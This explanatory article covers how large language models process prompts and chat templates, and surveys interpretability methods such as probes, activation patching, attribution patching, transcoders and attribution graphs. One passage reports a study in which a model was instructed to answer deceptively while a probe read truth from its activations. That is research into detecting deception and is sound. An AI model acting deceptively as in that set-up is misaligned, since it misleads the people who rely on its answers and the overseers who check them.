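# How large language models translate and converse, and how far their inner workings can be explained

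## What model weights are and what explaining a reply would mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people use the same models to translate. Engineers choose an architecture, the fixed plan of the computation, and a training procedure, which adjusts a vast collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. Programmers do not write rules for conversing or translating.

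Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Translation was among its first uses, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that the original transformer had a special two-part structure, an encoder and a decoder, to support translation. Many modern language models lack this structure and instead extend a single running text, but they can still translate.

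Mechanistic interpretability studies how networks like these produce their outputs. It has had more success explaining models' abilities than explaining particular replies, partly because "explain this reply" can mean several things. Telling those meanings apart requires knowing roughly what happens between the prompt and the next word.

### From a prompt to the next token

Take the prompt "English: The cat sleeps. French: Le chat". A competent model will continue it with "dort", the French for "sleeps".

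Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. This prompt is about ten tokens long. Tokens do not always match what a reader sees. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has a special "Caps Lock" token, so when it completes an acronym with "DAG", it produces the lower-case token "dag".

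Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of weights. That row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and it becomes the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds something it computes from the current vector. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the vector in the first layer holds hardly any information beyond the token's identity, and by the last layer a single matrix multiplication can turn the vector into a prediction.

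Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information between positions. For the current position *i*, a head computes a proportion a(i, j) for each position *j* up to and including *i*, and the proportions sum to one. It then mixes the vectors from those positions accordingly. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result as

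output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all j ≤ i,

where x(j) is the residual stream at position *j* and W is a matrix of weights belonging to that head. The proportions settle where the head copies from, and W settles what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, and researchers can study one without the other.

Neurons work on each position separately. A neuron multiplies the vector at its position by its input weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to get one number. It then scales its output vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. A common interpretation is that the input weights detect a pattern and the output vector is what the network adds when that pattern appears.

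*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, and only the heads take in vectors from earlier positions. The model has to predict the next token from the stream at the last position, that of "chat". So if it reliably writes "dort" after "sleeps" and "mange" after "eats", some head or chain of heads must be carrying information from the English verb to that position. We can infer this without examining the model's internals, but the inference doesn't tell us which heads carry the information or in what form.

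After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary held only "dort", "mange" and "sleeps", with scores of 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 95%, 5% and just under 1%. The software then usually either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes. It appends the chosen token, here "dort", to the text, and the model computes the next token from the longer text.

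Because the components only add to the stream, the score for "dort" is a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it out with one term for each head, one for each layer of neurons and one for the original token vector. Models also rescale the vector at several points, so the sum is exact only if one treats that scale as fixed. Much of the work on attribution starts from this decomposition.

### A chat is also text to continue

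Training usually begins with predicting text from a huge body of writing, which produces a base model. Given only the words "How do I boil an egg?", a base model might continue with a recipe, or with four more questions like those people ask on cooking forums. Developers then train it further, partly on text in the form of conversations. This later training is called post-training, and it also shapes the assistant's character.

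Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, explains that all language models of this kind continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have been trained for chat. When a user types the egg question into a chat window, software adds turn markers before the model runs. The model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn. After post-training, the most probable continuation is the beginning of a helpful answer, perhaps the word "Bring".

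The model processes this prompt in the same steps as the cat prompt. The last position now holds a turn marker, whose own vector has nothing to do with eggs, so any information from the question that affects the reply's first word must reach that position through attention heads. Earlier turns of the conversation and standing instructions from the developer work in the same way, because the software puts them into the prompt too, with the instructions at the top under their own marker. In one of Hugging Face's examples, such an instruction asks for the style of a pirate, and the reply begins with "Matey".

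The markers are a convention that varies between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share the same base model, but one brackets the user's messages and the other labels each speaker's role. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying. The software can also write the first words of the reply, which the model will then continue. For some models, the prompt contains other text that the user never sees. An example for the Qwen3 models, in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, ends with the assistant's opening marker followed by an empty pair of markers for written reasoning.

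### Why the weights are not an explanation

The weights don't change between prompts, so the model uses the same ones for the cat prompt and the egg prompt. Each prompt produces different activations, the numbers that the model computes along the way: the residual stream at every position, the output of every neuron, and the proportions in every head. The literature often calls those proportions "attention weights", an unfortunate name because they are activations and change with every prompt.

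Anyone can download all the weights of some very large models. One is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. Reading the parameters at one per second would take almost 89,000 years. The network routes each token through a small selection of its sub-networks, so only 104 billion parameters take part in processing any one token, and which ones are used depends on the text. Kimi K3 also departs from the textbook design. Based on the published configuration, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 layers that use a running summary of fixed size instead of the usual look-up over all earlier positions. Kimi K3's layers can also draw on the residual streams of earlier layers.

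With the weights and enough hardware, a researcher can rerun a reply and record every activation on the way. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that such a complete description is not an explanation. They were writing about networks that classify images or play Go. Researchers can describe such a network completely, they argued, but cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by citing its weights. In their view, the description is not compact enough. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short strategy for Go. They expected systems with broad abilities to be even harder to describe compactly, because much of what these systems must store is particular facts about the world that no rule generates.

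The argument seems half right for translation. No rule derives "fromage" from "cheese", so a complete account of what a translating model has stored will be at least as long as a dictionary. But one sentence is enough to describe how to look up a word in a dictionary of any length. There could likewise be a short account of how the model uses its stored vocabulary.

Researchers now dispute whether the parts of a network are readable at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the same company, Goodfire, likewise find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.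 Few people would have expected such a figure even three years ago. If it holds up, the pessimism of 2019 about the parts was too strong, but knowing what each neuron does would still leave open how neurons combine to produce "dort".

Labels can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a brain-imaging study in which the standard analysis of the time found regions predictive of social emotions in a dead fish. They cite similar reports in AI, where several popular methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation that sounds right therefore deserves little confidence until someone has tested it against an alternative.

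Raw activations are no easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe them as lists of numbers that are rich in information but opaque to a human reader. Even a simple question about a tiny model can be a research task. In one experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), an AI system is given the middle layers of a network of about 7.1 million parameters and asked what kind of text the network was trained on and which of its 24 heads copy from earlier in the text.

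Secrecy is therefore not the main obstacle. Anthropic has had full access to its own models, and its interpretability team long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help AI safety within 18 months.

### Four requests for an explanation

Someone who asks why the model wrote "dort" may want to know how it can translate at all, and the answer to that is a mechanism that works across sentences. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow from philosophy of science the standard that a mechanistic explanation identifies parts and activities, shows how their organisation produces the behaviour, and thereby makes clear how one could change it. Evidence for such an explanation has to come from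 many prompts. If researchers claim that certain heads fetch the source word, disabling those heads should spoil translations the researchers had not looked at before and leave unrelated abilities mostly intact. Lillicrap and Kording's test is far more demanding, since it requires a description good enough for programmers to build the network directly, without training. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and think the best choice depends on one's purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

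A narrower question is which components mattered for this output. The sum behind the score for "dort" gives a partial answer, since it shows how much each head added directly. But a head in an early layer may add nothing directly to the score and still be indispensable, because a later component depends on what it supplied. Researchers test for this by removing a component's contribution, or replacing its activation with one from a different prompt (activation patching), and measuring how much the output changes. The result applies to that prompt and may not hold for others. Ameisen and colleagues use graphs to trace the computation on one prompt, and separately analyze the connections that underlie mechanisms across many prompts. They found the general connections often harder to interpret.

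Explaining an output can also mean finding what would have changed it, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers delete or replace a token in the prompt and record the drop in the probability of "dort". Replacing "sleeps" with "eats" should lower it sharply. The word "French" is harder to test because "Le chat" also signals the target language, so deleting either one might change little, even though deleting both could change everything. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) identifies this failure to capture interactions as the weakness of testing one input at a time. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for interactions by averaging a token's effect over all subsets of the other tokens. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, and a chat of a thousand tokens has far too many to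 run, so researchers approximate. The choice of comparison also matters. Deleting the marker that opens the assistant's turn may transform a reply about eggs, but that doesn't help explain what the reply says about eggs.

Finally, someone asking for an explanation may want to know which training data caused the output. The most direct evidence would come from removing a document, retraining the model from scratch and seeing whether "dort" becomes less likely. This is too expensive for a large model, especially since it would have to be repeated for every document. Zhang and colleagues describe influence functions, which estimate the effect of retraining with less computation. They do this using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. The estimates rest on mathematical assumptions that large networks do not strictly satisfy. Even actual retraining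 can give a puzzling result. If the training text contains a thousand sentences that pair "sleeps" with "dort", removing any one of them will change almost nothing, so by this test no single sentence caused the translation.

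## Measuring how much a component contributes to an output

To find out which parts of a model contributed to "dort", a researcher can read the activations, or intervene by changing one of them and seeing what happens to the output. Reading takes less work and often suggests the first hypothesis, but it only shows that some information is present in the network. To show that the model uses that information, the researcher has to intervene.

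### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the residual stream at "chat" holds the target language. They collect that vector, h, from thousands of translation prompts, label each one with its target language, and fit weights W and b so that g(W·h + b) gives the right label, where g turns scores into a prediction. If the probe does well on new prompts, the language is decodable from h. But the probe is trained separately from the model, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) identifies this disconnect as a main limitation of the method, because the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The information could be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, and later components might never read it.

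The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream after a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, which gives the next token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For the cat prompt, it might rank "sleeps" first at one layer and "dort" first a few layers later. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may replace a middle layer's top token, and the model may depend on information that never reaches the top of the ranking. Middle layers are also hard to read with the lens because they hold information in a form that the unembedding matrix does not match. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the lens had a decoding accuracy of only about 5 to 8% in these layers. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer, raised this to between 30 and 36%. The correction makes the lens more like a probe, so it is similarly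 unclear whether the model uses the information that the lens decodes. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how multilingual models choose a script, therefore treats logit-lens readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on are also the ones that drive a model's answer. They instructed the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when labelling factual statements true or false, and used a probe that reads truth from its activations. They then broke the activations down into features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable properties. Only 12 of the 100 features that the probe weighted most heavily were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of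 the answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for those only on the probe's list. The features the probe weighted most heavily therefore had some effect on the answer, but they were a poor guide to what drove it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test by intervening.

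Researchers can determine whether an activation affects an output by intervening on it, because models are unusually easy to experiment on. They can rerun a model with the same weights and prompt, changing only that activation. If the output changes, the activation must be the cause.

### Swapping one activation

Activation patching, which borrows the new value from another run, needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. The cat prompt can serve as the matched prompt, since its English sentence is the one that "dort" translates. The mismatched prompt replaces "sleeps" with "eats". With invented figures, the procedure goes like this:

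1. Run the model on the matched prompt and store the activations. The probability of "dort" is 90%.
2. Run the model on the mismatched prompt. "Mange" is now the likely continuation, and "dort" has fallen to 2%.
3. Run the mismatched prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the stored output from step 1. All later components recompute using the swapped value.
4. Compare the probability of "dort" with step 2. If it has risen to 40%, the change in log-probability is ln 0.40 − ln 0.02, or about 3.0.

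The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for every head. Heads that make no difference to the verb will score close to zero.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the mismatched run into the matched one, and the two directions test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring a matched activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while inserting a mismatched one tests whether the original was necessary. For example, a neuron might promote "dort" only if one head has supplied the verb and another has supplied the target language, and the mismatched prompt might disrupt both. Restoring either head alone would not bring the answer back, but disrupting either one in the matched run would remove it. If two heads each supply the verb and one is enough, the pattern reverses, and disrupting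 them one at a time makes both look useless. A component near the end of the network can also restore the answer by itself, because its stored activation already includes the results of earlier computation.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, write the effect of a component as

IE(z) = M(z_orig) − M(z_cf).

IE stands for indirect effect. M, the output score, is the log-probability of a fixed reference translation after the right source sentence minus its log-probability after a mismatched one. z_orig is the component's activation on the matched prompt, and z_cf is its activation on the mismatched (counterfactual) prompt. A head with a positive effect shifts the output towards the correct translation, and one with a negative effect shifts it away.

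### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution and doesn't need a second prompt. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and may not be neutral. If a head always adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream, later layers will have adapted to it, and deleting it may disrupt components unrelated to the head's supposed job. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a model reduced by zero ablation had to keep more components to perform well than one reduced by mean ablation.

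Mean ablation can miss a head's contribution because the average preserves whatever the reference prompts have in common. If all the prompts are requests for French, a head that only signals "French" will still do so after ablation and will look unimportant. Either method also does some general damage to the model, so Brinton and colleagues, who used mean ablation, compared their chosen heads with the same number of random heads from the same layers. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) also used random heads as a control, but they set the heads' outputs to zero.

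Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of removing something from them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the basic formula as h + αv, where h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. A common way to get v, described in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), is to subtract the activations on one kind of prompt from those on a contrasting kind, such as "Love" and "Hate", and average the difference over many examples.

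If the output changes as intended, the added vector caused the change, but steering can push a model to an answer by a route that it doesn't normally take. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined two cases in which steering worked, one in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activation when the model switched tasks by itself. At the natural size, steering had little effect.

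### Estimating every effect at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component on each pair of prompts. Brinton and colleagues studied 56 translation directions with 100 examples each. For one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, exact patching of every head would have taken about 5.7 million runs. Patching neurons takes far more runs, because each neuron counts as a separate component at every position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the number of these components at 2.7 billion for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

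Attribution patching replaces the swap with an estimate:

IE(z) ≈ ∇M(z_orig) · (z_orig − z_cf).

The gradient ∇M(z_orig) measures how fast the score changes as the activation moves away from z_orig. Multiplying it by the change from z_orig to z_cf gives the effect of the swap if the score changes at a constant rate between them. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply z_orig and z_cf for every component. One backward pass supplies every gradient by working back from the score through the layers, reusing at each layer what it has already computed for later ones. Three passes per example therefore cover all the heads, or all the neurons, reducing the 5.7 million runs to 16,800 passes.

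The estimate fails when the rate isn't constant. Suppose M(z) = min(z, 1), so the score rises with z until it reaches 1 and then stays there. Let z_orig = 2 and z_cf = 0. The true effect is M(2) − M(0) = 1 − 0 = 1. But the gradient at z = 2 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × 2 = 0, even though the component is responsible for the whole score. Taking the gradient at z_cf instead gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is twice the true effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) used this function to show the problem with plain gradients, and proposed integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 is the correct answer. This method requires an extra pass for every point used on the path.

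Kramár and colleagues found such flat regions in real models' attention, where a head that already gives nearly all its attention to one position barely responds to small changes. They correct for this by recomputing the attention proportions exactly and estimating only the rest. They also describe how the estimate can fail when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. For example, if a component adds 10 to the score directly and takes away 9 through later components, its true effect is 1. If the estimate overstates the second part by a tenth, the total becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component drops far down the ranking.

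The size of this error varies a great deal. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate. They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the swap, and correct for it with a second-order term, which captures how the gradient is changing. That correction alone wouldn't fix the example above, where the curve is perfectly flat at z = 2 and the second-order term is also zero. Their multi-step version, which recalculates along the path, would give 0.8 with five steps.

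Outside those tests, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in one robot-control model (r = 0.089). Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many estimation errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so a few exact measurements can correct the remaining estimates. This correction reduced the error by up to 26% with the same amount of computation, and it also helped in a model with 32 billion parameters.

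The usual compromise, which Kramár and colleagues recommend, is to rank components by the estimate and then patch the top candidates exactly. This removes false positives but misses any component that the estimate wrongly scored near zero. Similarly, Brinton and colleagues ablated the heads they selected, which supports the claim that those heads matter but doesn't show which heads the estimate missed.

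### How the set-up changes the answer

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds those that store the prompt's language. In the cat example, swapping "sleeps" for "eats" won't reveal how the model selects French, because both prompts call for French. For this reason, Lasnier and colleagues corrupted their prompts in two ways. Each prompt contains five example translations before the sentence to translate. In one version, they replaced the translations in the examples with correct translations into various other languages. In the other, they replaced them with unrelated sentences in the target language. Patching with the two versions found largely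 different heads.

Some earlier studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the words for similar ones. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the measured contribution peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost vanished with swapped words. In a smaller GPT-2 model, noise made a head that helps with the task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping words.

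The measured contribution also depends on the metric. In the invented example, patching one head raised the probability of "dort" from 2% to 40%, and the matched prompt gave 90%. The patch closed 43% of the gap in probability and 79% of the gap in log-probability, and both figures are correct. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same addition to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, and that log-probability hardly changes once the right answer is well ahead. They most trust the difference between the scores of the right and wrong tokens, here "dort" and "mange", because each component adds to it more or less independently. This difference can still mislead, because a patch that damages the model may lower the score of "mange" more than that of "dort" and look like an improvement. They suggest calculating several metrics, which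 takes almost no extra computation once the runs are done.

Researchers must also choose which positions in the prompt to patch. Patching only at "chat" can detect the head that delivers the verb there, but not the earlier processing at "sleeps". Brinton and colleagues patch only at the last token of the prompt and acknowledge that this misses computations at earlier positions.

### When the output is a whole sentence

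When a model translates a single word, the next token is most or all of the answer. A translated sentence may run to thirty tokens, and a patch can affect each of them differently. Many will barely change, because French grammar or the preceding words already determine them. Lasnier and colleagues use the term "token position problem" for the question of where to measure the patch's effect.

Their solution is to look for the point at which the two prompts disagree most. They give the model a correct translation piece by piece, under the matched prompt and under the corrupted one, and record the probabilities for the next token at each step. They then compare the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

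D = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary,

where p is the distribution under the matched prompt and q the one under the corrupted prompt. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Take "Le chat dort" again, with "sleeps" changed to "eats" in the corrupted prompt. Both prompts predict "Le" and "chat" about equally well, so D is close to zero at those positions. At the third, suppose that one prompt gives "dort" 90% and "mange" 10%, and the other gives the reverse. D is then 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.76. The researchers append the translation up to that point, "Le chat", to both prompts and patch as they would for a single word.

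In their experiments, the choice of position mattered less than one might expect. For translation from English to French in Gemma-3-4B, measuring at the first token of the translation identified the same top two heads for the target language, and even a random position gave similar heads. They suggest that the first token is usually enough to show which language the model will write. In the 12-billion-parameter model, steering worked about equally well whichever position they chose, but smaller models were more sensitive to the choice.

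An alternative is to score the whole output. Brinton and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of every token in the reference translation. They follow a method that Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) developed in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* for behaviours spread across a long response, such as answering in verse. This avoids having to choose a position and includes effects late in the sentence. But a sum over thirty tokens can be the same for a head that determines one crucial word and a head that makes every word slightly more likely.

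## Tracing one answer through an attribution graph

Patching can show that a head mattered to an answer, but not what the head passed on or what later components did with it. Attribution graphs aim to trace those steps for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen and colleagues, who published their method in March 2025, replace part of the model with a substitute made of features. They then work out how the active features affected one another on that prompt and keep the links that mattered most to the output.

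### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues preferred learned features to the model's own neurons as the units of such a graph because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports useful graphs built from neurons alone.

The simplest way to learn features is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses an activation vector as a mixture of a few features from a long list. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write its computation as

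z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec · z + b_dec,

where h is the activation vector, z lists how active each feature is, and h′ is the reconstruction of h. The function f prevents negative values and sets many entries to zero. The list z is often at least 32 times as long as h, so a vector of 2,000 numbers might become a list of 64,000. Training pushes h′ towards h while keeping most of z at zero, and perhaps a few dozen entries stay active on any one token.

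To find out what a feature represents, researchers run a lot of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most. They also look at which output tokens it promotes. A person or another language model then writes a label, which may be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they tested it on all the two-digit additions, they found that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

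A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model, not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer of neurons and all later ones:

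y′(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ.

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that they add at layer ℓ.

This makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features passing along the same information. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer, but it also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model has such a loop, the simpler graph is inaccurate.

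Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. On average, 235 features were active on each token.

### Building the graph

The researchers first run the prompt through the original model and record its activations. If the transcoder replaced the neurons without any correction, its errors would build up from layer to layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers correct for this by adding an error term at each layer, equal to the neurons' true output minus the transcoder's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues call the corrected substitute a local replacement model. It gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on this prompt, because the error terms are fixed numbers recorded from that one run. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that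 the features describe the computation correctly.

Next, the researchers fix the attention proportions at the values the original model computed. They do the same for the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. The total input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms. The graph has a node for each of these and for each likely next token. The link from a source s to a target t has the value

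A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of it on the target's input, through all the fixed routes between them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, features for Texas and for naming a capital both promote a feature for saying "Austin". Suppose, with invented figures, that the Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and so contributes 1.5. The capital feature contributes 0.8 and an error term 0.2, for a total of 2.5. If the "Austin" feature has a threshold of 1.2, it is active. Without the Texas feature's contribution, the total would be 1.0 and the "Austin" feature would stay at zero.

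Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the links and scale those entering each node to add up to 1. In the example, 60% of the input to the "Austin" feature comes from Texas. If that feature supplies 50% of the input to the output token "Austin", the route from Texas through it counts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A direct link from Texas worth 0.1 would bring the total influence of Texas to 0.4. For the whole graph, the calculation is

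B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A is now the table of scaled links and each further power covers routes with one more step. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the links that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500.

Hundreds of nodes may remain, many of them near-duplicates. In a prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three features into a group called a supernode. They did this by hand because no automatic method they tried covered every grouping they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering method to reduce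 the manual work.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing features in that model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Such tests are not fully independent of the graph, because both use the same weights. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature will almost automatically weaken the features it links to directly, so the informative results are the effects further along, especially on the model's output.

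### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* and its English and Chinese equivalents. Each prompt ends just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token is the answer. Haiku completed all three correctly, with "grand" in French.

The three graphs are similar. At the word for "small", early layers have features for size. At the last position, middle layers have features for opposites, which are active just before the model gives the opposite of a recent adjective. Together, these two groups activate features for largeness. Other features at the last position depend on the language of the text. Some are active at an opening quotation mark in French, for example, and others at the beginning of a French document. These help the model give the word for "large" in the right language.

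The groups the researchers described as multilingual contain 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after pruning. So most of the features were active in all three languages, but their influence on the answer varied considerably. These counts come from a single question and exclude features in the language-specific groups.

Three experiments changed one part of the computation at a time:

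- To change the operation, the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- To change the word being operated on, they replaced the size features at "small", "petit" and "小" with heat features from an English prompt containing "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language each time.
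- To change the language, they replaced the early language features at the last position with those for another language. Haiku then gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

In the first two experiments, features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese, which is the best evidence in the study that the model computes the answer in a shared form. But the swaps had to be strong. For the synonyms, the researchers set the features to six times their activation on the original synonym prompt, and the answer did not change below about four times that level. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strengths are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. As with other strong steering, the swaps are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute.

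The languages shared features for largeness, but these often promoted the English words "large" and "big" more strongly than their equivalents in other languages. Answers in those languages relied more on language-specific output features. The features for an English quotation mark promoted the English word mostly indirectly, by suppressing other features that would have suppressed it. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output of a multilingual representation.

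To test whether this sharing extends beyond one question, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They measured the overlap between two versions as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. If one version activates 60 features, the other activates 50, and 30 are active in both, the overlap is 30/80, or 37.5%. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

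Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the network. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku is more than twice that in the smaller model. Comparing two models gives only weak evidence that size has this effect in general. The result also depends on how finely the transcoder divides concepts. When Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

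### The step missing from the graph

The French graph contains features for "small", "opposite" and "large", but does not show how the first two produce the third. Lindsey and colleagues traced this gap to attention. The features for opposites seem to act by changing where certain heads attend, which the method cannot show because it fixes the attention proportions in advance.

For some prompts, the gap removes almost all of the explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph connects the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model copied that word rather than any other. Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph connects the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified the right answer.

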